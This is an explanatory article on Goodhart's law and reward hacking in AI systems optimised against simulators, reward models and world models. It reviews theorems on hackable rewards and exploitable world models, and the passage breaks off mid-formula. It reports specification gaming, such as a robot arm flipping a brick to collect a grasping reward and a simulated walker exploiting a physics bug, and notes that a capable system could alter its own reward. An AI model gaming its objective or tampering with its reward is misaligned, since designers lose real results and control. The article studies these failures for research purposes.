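# Goodhart's law in systems that optimise against a fixed model: high scores, specification gaps and missing understanding

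## What does it mean to optimise against a fixed model?

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. A similar problem arises in artificial intelligence when a system learns or plans against a formal stand-in for the world, such as a simulator or a program that grades answers. The system searches for whatever scores best, and that is sometimes not what its designers wanted.

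In a simple example from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts its behaviour towards those that earned a numerical reward. Rewarding only a finished stack did not work, because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks a brick and so had nothing to learn from. The team therefore added rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the completed stack.

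The team used the brick's height to detect whether the arm had grasped it. A brick at least 3 centimetres above the table counted as grasped because, according to the list of rewards, this is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That was false in one version of the reward, where the program measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retold the episode in a simpler form, in which the program rewards the height of the brick's underside and turning the brick upside down is enough to earn the reward.

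The team found the mistake while they were still designing the reward, and their final system stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. But the learning algorithm had worked correctly in the failed version too. The *intended objective*, what the designers want to happen in the world, was one brick on top of another. The *proxy objective*, the formal quantity that the system actually maximises, was a sum of rewards that a flipped brick could also earn. Scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the intention is called *specification gaming*, or reward hacking.

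Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to test learning algorithms should be pleased by the flip, since the algorithm found a new way to reach its objective. They compare it with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played on its way to beating Lee Sedol and which surprised human experts. In their view, the two solutions lie on one spectrum, and nobody has an objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones. Which kind the designers get depends on whether they specified the task correctly.

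### The law before machine learning

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and one of his early tasks was to find out whether the demand for money followed a predictable pattern. He recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that in 1970 it seemed to, both for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this result to argue for dropping its direct limits on bank lending. If the demand for money responded reliably to interest rates, the Bank could rely on changing those rates instead. The new system began in 1971.

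Within a couple of years the equation for £M3 had broken down, though the one for M1 held up. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart put much of the blame on the new system itself. It encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. He found that these equations also did badly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown almost always came in the central bank's preferred indicator.

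Goodhart turned this into a joke for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. His paper there, *Problems of Monetary Management*, contains the first reference to the law, according to the Reserve Bank's *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a version in which a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody leans on it to control something. Goodhart later left out "tend to" and called the original a "jocular footnote". The hedged version is better, given how little evidence he had. Some further support came later from Andersen (1985), cited in the Reserve Bank discussion paper *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*. Andersen compared developed economies and found that in each country the targeted measure of money behaved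 differently from the other measures.

Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was rephrasing Hoskin (1996), *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, which gave the law as the rule that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Her version appears in Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities. In the same passage, which is about examinations, she argued that the more people expect good results, the less well the results distinguish between candidates.

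The American psychologist Donald Campbell probably preceded Goodhart, making a similar point about social statistics in versions that go back to 1969. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says the two men discovered it independently, Campbell first. Campbell's law, which the blog post *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* quotes in full, makes a stronger claim than Goodhart's. Campbell held that relying on an indicator for social decisions corrupts the indicator and also distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. For example, a school that teaches only to the test ends up with misleading marks and worse teaching.

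Economists had met the same failure in their estimated models. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data partly reflect how people responded to past policy, so a model fitted to those data can mislead a government that uses it to choose a new policy. As *The Australian Demand Function for Money* explains, this means that trying to rely on a stable demand for money may itself make that demand unstable.

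In all these examples people change what they do, but nobody reacted to DeepMind's reward. The link between a brick's height and a firm grasp held for the movements the team had in mind and failed for one they had not thought of, and a search through enough movements found that movement. Goodhart's law covers both situations (Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants), but cases like the brick are easier to analyse because the system optimises against a *fixed model*, a formal stand-in for the world, or for the designers' judgement, that does not change during optimisation. The designers may rewrite the model between training runs, as DeepMind's team did, but any error in it remains throughout a run.

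### The formal environment and its link to the world

Researchers usually describe such a stand-in as a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. A toy version of the brick task illustrates the parts of this model.

The *states* are the situations that the model distinguishes. The toy example has three, with the brick on the table, upside down, or on top of the other brick. The *actions* are the choices open to the system. When the brick is on the table, the arm can flip it or try to stack it. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state after an action. Suppose that flipping always works, and that stacking works half the time and otherwise leaves the brick on the table. Under the Markov assumption, these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

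The *reward* is a number that the system receives at each step. In this example, as in the mistaken version of the DeepMind task, the reward is 1 when the brick's underside ends up high, whether the system flips the brick or stacks it, and the attempt then ends. The *discount*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Here γ = 0.9, so a reward at the second step counts for 0.9 of its value and one at the third step for 0.81.

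A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's action, or the odds of each action, in every state. The *expected return* of a policy π is the average, over everything that chance might do, of its discounted rewards added together:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The policy "always flip" gets a reward of 1 immediately, so its expected return is 1. The policy "keep trying to stack" gets a reward of 1 with probability one half, and otherwise tries again one step later, with future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9. Its expected return is J = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × J, so J ≈ 0.91. A system that maximises expected return will therefore flip the brick. If the designers change only the reward for a flip, from 1 to 0, the expected return from flipping drops to 0 while the return from stacking stays at 0.91. The same search through the same environment then produces the behaviour they wanted.

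The real experiment had the same structure on a much larger scale. Popov and colleagues gave the program the angles and speeds of the arm's nine joints and the positions of the two bricks. The program set the velocity of each joint every 50 milliseconds, for 150 steps. Because rewards arrived at each step, maximising their sum could also lead to other unintended behaviour. In one version, the arm would not stack the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

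The returns of 1 and 0.91 would be the same if the states were named A, B and C. They have a meaning in the world only through a *mapping* that pairs each state with a real situation and each action with a real movement, and so pairs every run of the formal environment with a course of real events. A high return is good news only if real movements lead to the matching real situations about as often as the transition model predicts, and if the runs with higher returns are the ones the designers would prefer. Calculations inside the environment can't establish either condition, so somebody has to observe the real arms and bricks.

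DeepMind's team did some of that checking. They matched the simulated arm closely to a real one in their laboratory, ran early experiments on both, and generally found similar performance and learning speed. They also acknowledged that the simulation supplied each brick's exact position, which a real robot would need extra instruments to measure. When they first tried learning to grasp from raw visual information instead, the success rate was about 80%, compared with 99.2% with the positions supplied.

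Most of the assumptions in such a mapping never get written down. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that directs road traffic, whose designers have assumed, probably without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. The paper also describes a deeper mismatch between formal environments and real ones. In a formal environment, the system's actions normally can't change the reward, but outside a sealed simulation the reward is a file on some computer or a preference in somebody's head, and a capable enough system could alter either.

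The fixed models in current use differ in what they stand in for:

- The exact rules of a game such as Go settle what follows from each move and who has won.
- A simulator, such as the physics engine MuJoCo in the brick experiment, computes the next state from equations that people wrote.
- A learned transition model, often called a world model, is a network that predicts the next state after training on recorded experience.
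- A reward model is a network that predicts which output people would prefer, after training on human comparisons.
- A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects an answer mechanically, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests.

Simulators and world models stand in for the behaviour of the world, while reward models and verifiers stand in for the designers' judgement of results. The rules of a game do both, and for someone who only wants to win the game, they hardly differ from what they stand for.

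### Three ways to score well and fail

A *specification gap* is a difference between what the formal objective and environment define and what the designers meant. The standard example is the flipped brick, which is not on top of the other brick even inside the simulation.

A *model error* is a difference between how the fixed model behaves and how the world behaves. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible because of a bug in the simulator.

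A *failure of learning* occurs when the specification and the rules are correct but the trained system still lacks the intended competence, as when a Go program that beats champions loses to an odd strategy that was rare in its training. A high score can hide this failure because expected return weights each situation by how often it comes up. An arm that fails from one starting position in a thousand loses about a thousandth of its return. The 45 failures in DeepMind's 1,000 stacking trials may be of this kind, although some starting positions may have left the arm too little time.

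Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so they consider the sliding robot as much a case of specification gaming as the flipped brick. Keeping the two apart is useful in practice because a more accurate physics engine would stop the robot from sliding but wouldn't prevent the brick from being flipped, which is just as easy on a real table.

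More optimisation also affects the three differently. If the specification and the rules are right, the designers would be happy with the policy that has the highest possible return, so a failure of learning shrinks as the system gets closer to that policy. With a specification gap or a model error, the policy with the highest return may be one they would reject, and a weak learner may never find it. Krakovna and colleagues note that, in reward design, a poorer algorithm can end up nearer to the intended result than a very good one because it misses the intricate solution.

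## Why does harder optimisation pick out the model's errors?

A stronger search can leave designers worse off than a weaker one because an option can score well in two ways. Let M be the score that the fixed model gives to an option, such as a policy or a robot design, and let G be the option's true value to the designers. The difference between them is the model's error about that option:

M = G + error

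The error is positive when the model overrates the option. A search for high M favours options with a large positive error just as much as options with a high G, because a point of error adds as much to the score as a point of true value. How much this matters depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard the system searches. One simple measure of this pressure is the number of options the system compares.

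### The optimiser's curse

Suppose G and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54 on average, so the best-scoring of ten options has an expected M of √2 × 1.54 ≈ 2.18. Since G and the error have the same distribution, each makes up half of a given score on average, so the winner's expected G and expected error are both about 1.09.

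If the system compares 1,000 options, the average largest draw rises to about 3.24, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The winner's expected M is then about 4.58 and its expected G about 2.29. The score overstates the value by more than before, but the value has also doubled, so the designers were right to search harder. They still lose some value to the errors, because if they could have seen G directly, they would have picked an option worth 3.24 on average.

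*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this overstatement its name. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that it can occur even when the model's scores are right on average. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best option, but its true value is no higher. So the model overrates the winner by at least as much as it overrates the best option, and for the best option that amount averages zero.

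The size of the curse depends on how much the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler considered three options of equal true value, estimated with independent errors of standard deviation 1, and found an expected disappointment of 0.85. If the true values are one unit apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

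Errors that all the options share do less harm. Smith and Winkler point out that rival plans for developing an oil field may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there, so a mistake in it raises or lowers the estimated value of every plan together. A simulator that overrates every robot by the same amount still ranks the robots correctly. Errors that differ between options cause the trouble, and rerunning the simulator won't average them out because it makes the same errors each time.

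The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. Such an estimate still causes problems for anyone who plans around it. For example, companies often run randomised trials of product changes and launch the ones that did best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues say in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) that the measured effects of the launched changes are often too high.

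The usual remedy, which Smith and Winkler also recommend, is to treat each score as noisy evidence and pull it towards the value expected beforehand. In the example above this means halving every score, which corrects the estimates without changing the ranking. When some scores are noisier than others, the ranking can change too. Suppose that one option scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 1. If G has variance 1, the best estimates of their true values are 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 and 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the option with the lower score is the better choice. Ben-Haim objects that this method requires probability distributions, and it often isn't clear where they would come from.

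### When large errors are common

In the example, G's continued rise depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. They are more common under a *heavy-tailed* distribution such as a power law, where the chance of an error larger than x falls only as a power of x.

To see why the tail matters, suppose the system keeps only options whose score passes some bar, and that one option is good (G = 1) and another is bad (G = 0). The good option can pass with an error one point smaller than the bad option needs. The table shows how many times more likely the good option is to pass when the error is standard normal, exponential with mean 1, or power-law with a tail that falls as x to the power −2.5.

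| Score needed | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 291 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Raising the bar increases a good option's advantage over a bad one when errors are normal, and leaves it unchanged when they are exponential. When errors follow a power law, the advantage shrinks as the bar rises, and at a bar of 100 the good option is only 1.03 times as likely to pass. By then almost everything that passes does so because of a huge error, so an extra point of true value hardly helps.

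In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work this out for several combinations of goal and error. They select the top fraction of options by M, then check whether M and G are still correlated among those options. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless for the goal and strong when it harms the goal. All but one of their theorems assume that the error is independent of G.

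When G and the error are both normal, the correlation between score and G among the top options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly, and G goes on rising. The correlation shrinks because options that pass a very high bar have nearly the same score while their true values still vary, so small differences in score are a poor guide to which option is better. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. They drop the independence assumption and show that the result still holds when G and the error are jointly normal and correlated, as long as G varies more than the error does.

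Next, El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the error is exponentially distributed. Raising the bar for selection then increases the average G of the selected options only up to a point. If the average error is 0.1, their formula puts that limit at about 0.90.

The harmful case keeps the same evenly spread goal but has a power-law error with finite variance. As selection tightens, average G climbs close to its maximum, then drops sharply and eventually returns to 0.5, its average without selection. The drop can begin early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest it may be unwise to select a smaller fraction than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. If M and G have a correlation of 0.99 across all options, that means keeping at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

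These figures apply to a goal with a ceiling. If G also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, a very high score usually reflects a very high true value, so M is an excellent guide to G among the highest-scoring options. When the error's tail is heavier, harder selection eventually starts to lower G, but perhaps only after a great deal of selection. In one of their examples, with an error 1/256 as large as the goal's spread, this began at around the best option in four million. In their numerical results for an error with a log-normal distribution, G rose, fell and then rose again, but they could not prove this and are unsure how reliable the computation is.

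Even in the harmful case, over-optimisation can lose everything that selection gained but can't do worse on average than picking at random, as long as the error is independent of G. A higher G never makes an option less likely to pass the bar, so the average G of the selected options can't fall below the average of all the options. The Alignment Forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* likewise notes that its assumptions, which include independence, rule out unlimited harm.

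If the error isn't independent of G, there is no such floor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, but has its heaviest tail among the worst options. As selection tightens, average G falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi found another case, in which the largest errors tend to occur where G is small. In that case, average G falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail isn't always worse. The outcome also depends on which options have the large errors.

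El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated recommendation algorithms whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The score underestimates how strongly this happens. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with true value, but the highest-scoring candidate had a true value of only 986, while the best candidate had 56,539. They say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a score can correlate strongly with true value overall, and a search that maximises it can still return a poor option.

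Designers seldom know what the tail of their model's errors looks like. An ordinary sample of options contains few extreme errors, so checking the model on one reveals little about the region that a strong search will reach. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that the tail also matters when a penalty keeps a language model, such as a chatbot, close to its starting behaviour.

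### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The analysis so far covers selection from a population of options. Manheim and Garrabrant place this kind of failure in a wider classification of four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together but call for different remedies.

The *regressional* variant is the optimiser's curse again, because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is usually the mildest of the four, since the top-scoring option is still the best choice when the noise is light-tailed and of equal size across options. Designers can look for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely, shrink their estimates, or measure the top-scoring option again with an instrument whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

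In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Someone who has learned on ordinary days how wind readings relate to damage will underestimate the damage in a hurricane. The same happens when a researcher fits a simple curve to data from a narrow range and then optimises far outside it, where terms that looked negligible dominate. Shrinking every score by a constant factor doesn't help, because the error is no longer random noise of a known size. Gathering data from the extreme region helps, as does stopping before reaching it.

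The *causal* variant arises when someone acts on the world and the action breaks the relationship between proxy and goal. Wind records may correctly identify a windy site, but if a company builds enough windmills there, the windmills slow the wind. In a cruder case, a teacher raises a pupil's marks by altering them, which teaches the pupil nothing. Someone who only chooses between existing sites or pupils avoids this problem. Anyone who has to intervene needs to know whether raising the proxy causes the goal to rise, and the surest way to find out is a small experiment.

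The *adversarial* variant involves other agents with goals of their own. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people responded by breeding cobras to kill. Goodhart's banks, which changed their business when the Bank of England changed its rules, seem closest to this variant, which is the hardest to remedy. Keeping the measure secret may work for a while, but fitting it more closely to past data won't, because people will change their behaviour in response to the new measure too.

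The adversarial variant mostly doesn't apply when the model is fixed, but the other three do, and a single failure can belong to more than one of them. DeepMind's flipped brick is extremal because the movement was outside the range the designers had considered, and also causal because the arm raised the measured height without grasping the brick.

### Policies as points in a shape

In reinforcement learning, a version of the problem can arise without any random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it by representing policies as points in space.

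For each state and action, count how often a policy takes that action in that state, giving later visits less weight according to the discount γ. Write this visit frequency as η(s, a), and the reward for that state and action as R(s, a). The policy's expected return is then a simple sum:

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a)

In the toy version of the brick task, the policy "keep trying to stack" makes 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … ≈ 1.82 discounted attempts. Each attempt earns 0.5 on average, so the return is 0.91, as before.

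A policy's visit frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Each corner is a policy that never chooses at random. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy has a higher return the further it lies in that direction. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between two reward functions after removing the parts of each that no policy can affect. Two rewards rank all policies identically if the angle is zero, and order some policies differently if it is larger. Rewards are called *hackable* if they put some pair of policies in opposite orders, and theorems about hackability concern how hard this is to avoid.

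A small invented example has the same geometry. A cleaning robot finds a dirty room half the time and a clean room the other half, and in each case it can run or stay idle. Running is worth 6 to its owner in a dirty room and −2 in a clean one, where it wastes power. But the proxy reward counts activity, so it gives 6 for running in a dirty room and 2 for running in a clean one. Idling is worth 0 on both measures. Since the robot has two independent choices, the polytope is a square, and an untrained robot that acts at random starts in the middle.

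| Policy | Runs in dirty rooms | Runs in clean rooms | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| First contact with the edge | 100% | 67% | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| Best for the proxy | 100% | 100% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Best for the owner | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Training follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, so the robot increases its running in dirty rooms three times as fast as its running in clean ones. The true return rises at first, because the gain in the dirty rooms outweighs the waste in the clean ones. Once the robot runs in every dirty room, it has reached the edge of the square and can raise the proxy only by running more often in clean rooms, which lowers the true return.

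Karwowski and colleagues show that this holds much more generally. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, the true return must rise at first. The path has to turn each time it meets a new face, and after a turn the true return may start to fall. Each turn also takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy gains less with each step and the true return becomes more likely to fall. More optimisation pressure can therefore do harm even though the proxy's error stays the same throughout training.

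To see how often the true return falls in this way, they generated many small environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They describe the effect as common but not universal, which seems fair. The exact percentage is a poor guide to real projects because it depends on how they drew the rewards and counts any drop, however small. Even without a drop, the proxy may have been poor, because the true return may have risen only a little and then stopped.

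The same geometry provides a rule for stopping early. The designers need an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each training step, they measure the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved through the polytope, and they stop when this rate falls below sin θ times its maximum. For the cleaning robot the angle is about 37 degrees, so the threshold is 60% of the maximum. The robot gains at the maximum rate until it reaches the edge and at only 32% of it afterwards, so training stops at the edge. The true return there is 2.33, which is the highest on the robot's path but less than the 3.00 that the owner could have had. If the owner had known that the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 26% and training would have continued safely, because no true reward within 15 degrees of the proxy falls along that edge.

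In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment, because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the permitted angle would begin to fall. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The method also needs θ to be at least as large as the real angle. If θ is too small, the result can in the worst case be as bad as with no early stopping. Estimating the angle directly requires a way of evaluating the true reward, such as expert judgement.

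## Can an imperfect objective or world model ever be safe to optimise?

The cleaning robot's proxy did harm because it ranked running in every room above running only in the dirty ones, the reverse of the true order. If a proxy never reversed the true order of two policies, designers could optimise it as hard as they liked, because no gain on the proxy would lower the true return. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for such proxies and found hardly any. They prove only that a reversed pair exists somewhere among the policies.

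Stated exactly, two reward functions are hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Both inequalities are strict, so a proxy may tie two policies that the true reward separates. That seems to leave room for proxies that are simpler than the true reward and still safe.

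Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. Their true values are 1 and 2, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never reverses the true order of two policies, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

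But this second proxy is safe only if the robot has to make a definite choice about each room. If it can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable, because it can rank a worse policy above a better one. For example, cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5, while cleaning the kitchen every time scores 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.

### The theorems about rewards

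The same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A reward is *trivial* if every policy gets the same return from it, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all policies identically. A set of policies contains an *open set* if it includes some policy and every other policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that on any set of policies containing an open set, an unhackable pair of rewards must be equivalent or include a trivial one.

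The proof uses the polytope of visit frequencies. A policy's return is linear in those frequencies, so policies with the same return lie on a flat slice through the polytope, and a reward's slices for different returns are parallel. Each of the two rewards has a slice through any given policy inside the open set. If these two slices cross at an angle, the wedge between them contains policies that are better than the given one under one reward and worse under the other. The slices of an unhackable pair must therefore coincide. Since each reward's slices are parallel, the two rewards then agree about every tie and must rank the policies either identically or in the opposite order. The opposite order is hackable, so the rewards are equivalent.

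Functions in general don't behave like this. The Alignment Forum post *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the work, gives the example of ReLU and tanh, two functions common in neural networks. ReLU turns every negative number into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged, while tanh is an S-shaped curve that always rises. The two functions never rank a pair of numbers in opposite orders, even though ReLU gives all negative numbers the same value. A reward can't simplify another reward in this way, because a linear function that is flat in every direction in one region is flat everywhere.

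The theorem still applies if designers consider only the policies that a good learner is likely to produce. Examples are the policies within some small distance of the best return, and those that take one favoured action at least 99% of the time in each state. The theorem covers both sets because each contains an open set. It also applies to the set of all policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy. Keeping only policies within 0.01 of the best proxy return does ensure that any two differ by at most 0.01 on the proxy, but their true returns may be much further apart.

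Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never choose at random, are different. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward, a finite set has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to that reward. They find one by gradually changing the true reward into its reverse. Some pair of policies must swap order during this change, and they tie just before they swap. The reward at the first tie no longer distinguishes that pair, but it doesn't reverse the order of any policies.

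*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) makes a small correction to this argument. The original theorem required only that two policies have different visit frequencies. But if a set contains exactly two policies, a proxy can only rank them correctly, rank them wrongly or tie them, and a tie makes the proxy trivial. The same problem occurs whenever all the policies' visit frequencies lie on a single line, because one tie then forces all the others. The corrected theorem excludes that case, which is easy to avoid in practice.

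Even the corrected theorem is of little use to designers. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orderings of these policies, and that forcing any three of them to tie makes the fourth tie too. The Alignment Forum summary also expresses doubt that the result is very useful, because making the kind of proxy the theorem describes essentially takes only a slight change to the true reward. A designer who could specify a reward that close to the true one would have little need for a proxy.

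### World models need a different proof

An error in the transition model can also swap two policies. Keep the reward fixed, and let J with a subscript T or T′ be the expected return when transitions follow T or T′. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the two models *exploitable* if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π) < J_T′(π′)

One of their constructions works like a machine with two buttons. The machine earns 1 at each step until it breaks, then nothing forever. In the real machine, the left button is harmless, and each press of the right button has a 1% chance of breaking the machine. The learned model swaps the buttons. With a discount of 10/11, always pressing left in the real machine returns 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11. Always pressing right returns 10, because the 99% chance of survival lowers the effective discount to 0.9. The learned model reverses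 these returns, so a system that plans with it will choose the wrong button, even though none of the model's probabilities is off by more than one percentage point.

The 2022 proof doesn't extend to cases like this. When only the reward changes, a policy's visit frequencies stay the same, so two rewards are two linear functions on the same polytope. When the transitions change, the frequencies change too, so each model has its own polytope. The same policy is at a different point in each, and there are no common slices to compare. The return also isn't linear in the transition probabilities. Raising the right button's chance of breaking the machine from 0 to 1% lowers the return by 1 point, but raising it from 1% to 2% lowers it by only another 0.83, because a machine that has already broken can't break again.

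For policies with memory, it is easy to prove that two measures of return rank all policies identically if neither measure is constant and they never put a pair of policies in opposite orders. The proof covers both rewards and transition models. Under these conditions, some policy is best on both measures and some policy is worst on both. A system with memory can toss a weighted coin once at the start and then stick to either the best policy or the worst. As the probability of picking the best rises from 0 to 1, the return on each measure rises linearly from its minimum to its maximum, so any other policy matches the mixture at some probability on each measure. If those two probabilities differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, contradicting the assumption. Each policy therefore has the same matching probability on both measures,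 and ranking policies by that probability gives the order on both.

An ordinary policy can't toss a coin once and follow the result throughout, because it chooses afresh in each state and has no memory of earlier tosses. In a hallway, a system that tosses once moves steadily left or steadily right, while one that tosses at every step wanders back and forth.

For ordinary policies, Bhamidipaty and colleagues work directly with the action probabilities. If the system presses the right button with probability p at every step, its real return is 11/(1 + 0.1p) and its return in the learned model is 11/(1 + 0.1(1 − p)). In any finite environment, the return is likewise a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. These functions are smooth, and their behaviour in one small region determines their behaviour everywhere.

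Each return has a *gradient* at every policy, the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises that return fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy in the open set, a small change to that policy can raise one return and lower the other. The two returns then rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. This happens at every value of p in the button example, since pressing the right button more often lowers the real return and raises the predicted one.

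Two models can avoid a swap only if the gradients of their returns point in the same direction throughout the open set. The gradients must then also agree in direction for all policies that give every action some probability. Among those policies, the ones with equal returns under one model form a connected surface. The other return is also constant along this surface, because its gradient points in the same direction. One return is therefore an increasing function of the other, and the two models are equivalent. So any two transition models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, including the sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies.

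The proof doesn't depend on why the two returns differ, so it also proves the 2022 theorem about rewards. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show that for any exploitable pair of models, one can build a second reward that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the original environment. The converse is false. If the reward depends only on which button the system presses, a world model's error about what happens next doesn't change how policies rank, though a wrong reward still could.

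The 2022 guarantee for rewards on finite sets of policies does not carry over to transition models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a task that can start in either of two states, each with a correct action that earns a reward of 1. They compare a policy that is always correct, one that is always wrong, and one that is correct in only one of the states. Whatever the transition probabilities, the third policy's return lies between the other two. Every model therefore ranks the three policies the same way, so no model is both safe and not equivalent to the true one. No model is exploitable on this set either, so the example doesn't show that finite sets are dangerous. The conditions that would restore the guarantee are unknown, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues doubt that there are any simple ones.

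### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Designers can ignore a swap that costs them almost nothing. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, e, and count a swap only if both models are wrong about each other by more than that:

J_T(π) − J_T(π′) > e and J_T′(π′) − J_T′(π) > e

The model error, d, is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for the next state, across all states and actions. For each state and action, the difference is the amount of probability you would have to move in one model to match the other. In the button example, d is 0.01.

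They then derive a *safe horizon*:

H = ((1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)) / 2

The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter at discount γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is also the highest possible return, and no swap larger than e exists in both directions as long as the effective horizon is at most H.

The formula depends on a result by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, about how far a model can misjudge a single policy. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − d of the overlap between the real and predicted distributions over states survives. After t steps the overlap is still at least (1 − d)^t. Adding up the possible losses gives a maximum error in the return, with h for the effective horizon, of

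B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)d)

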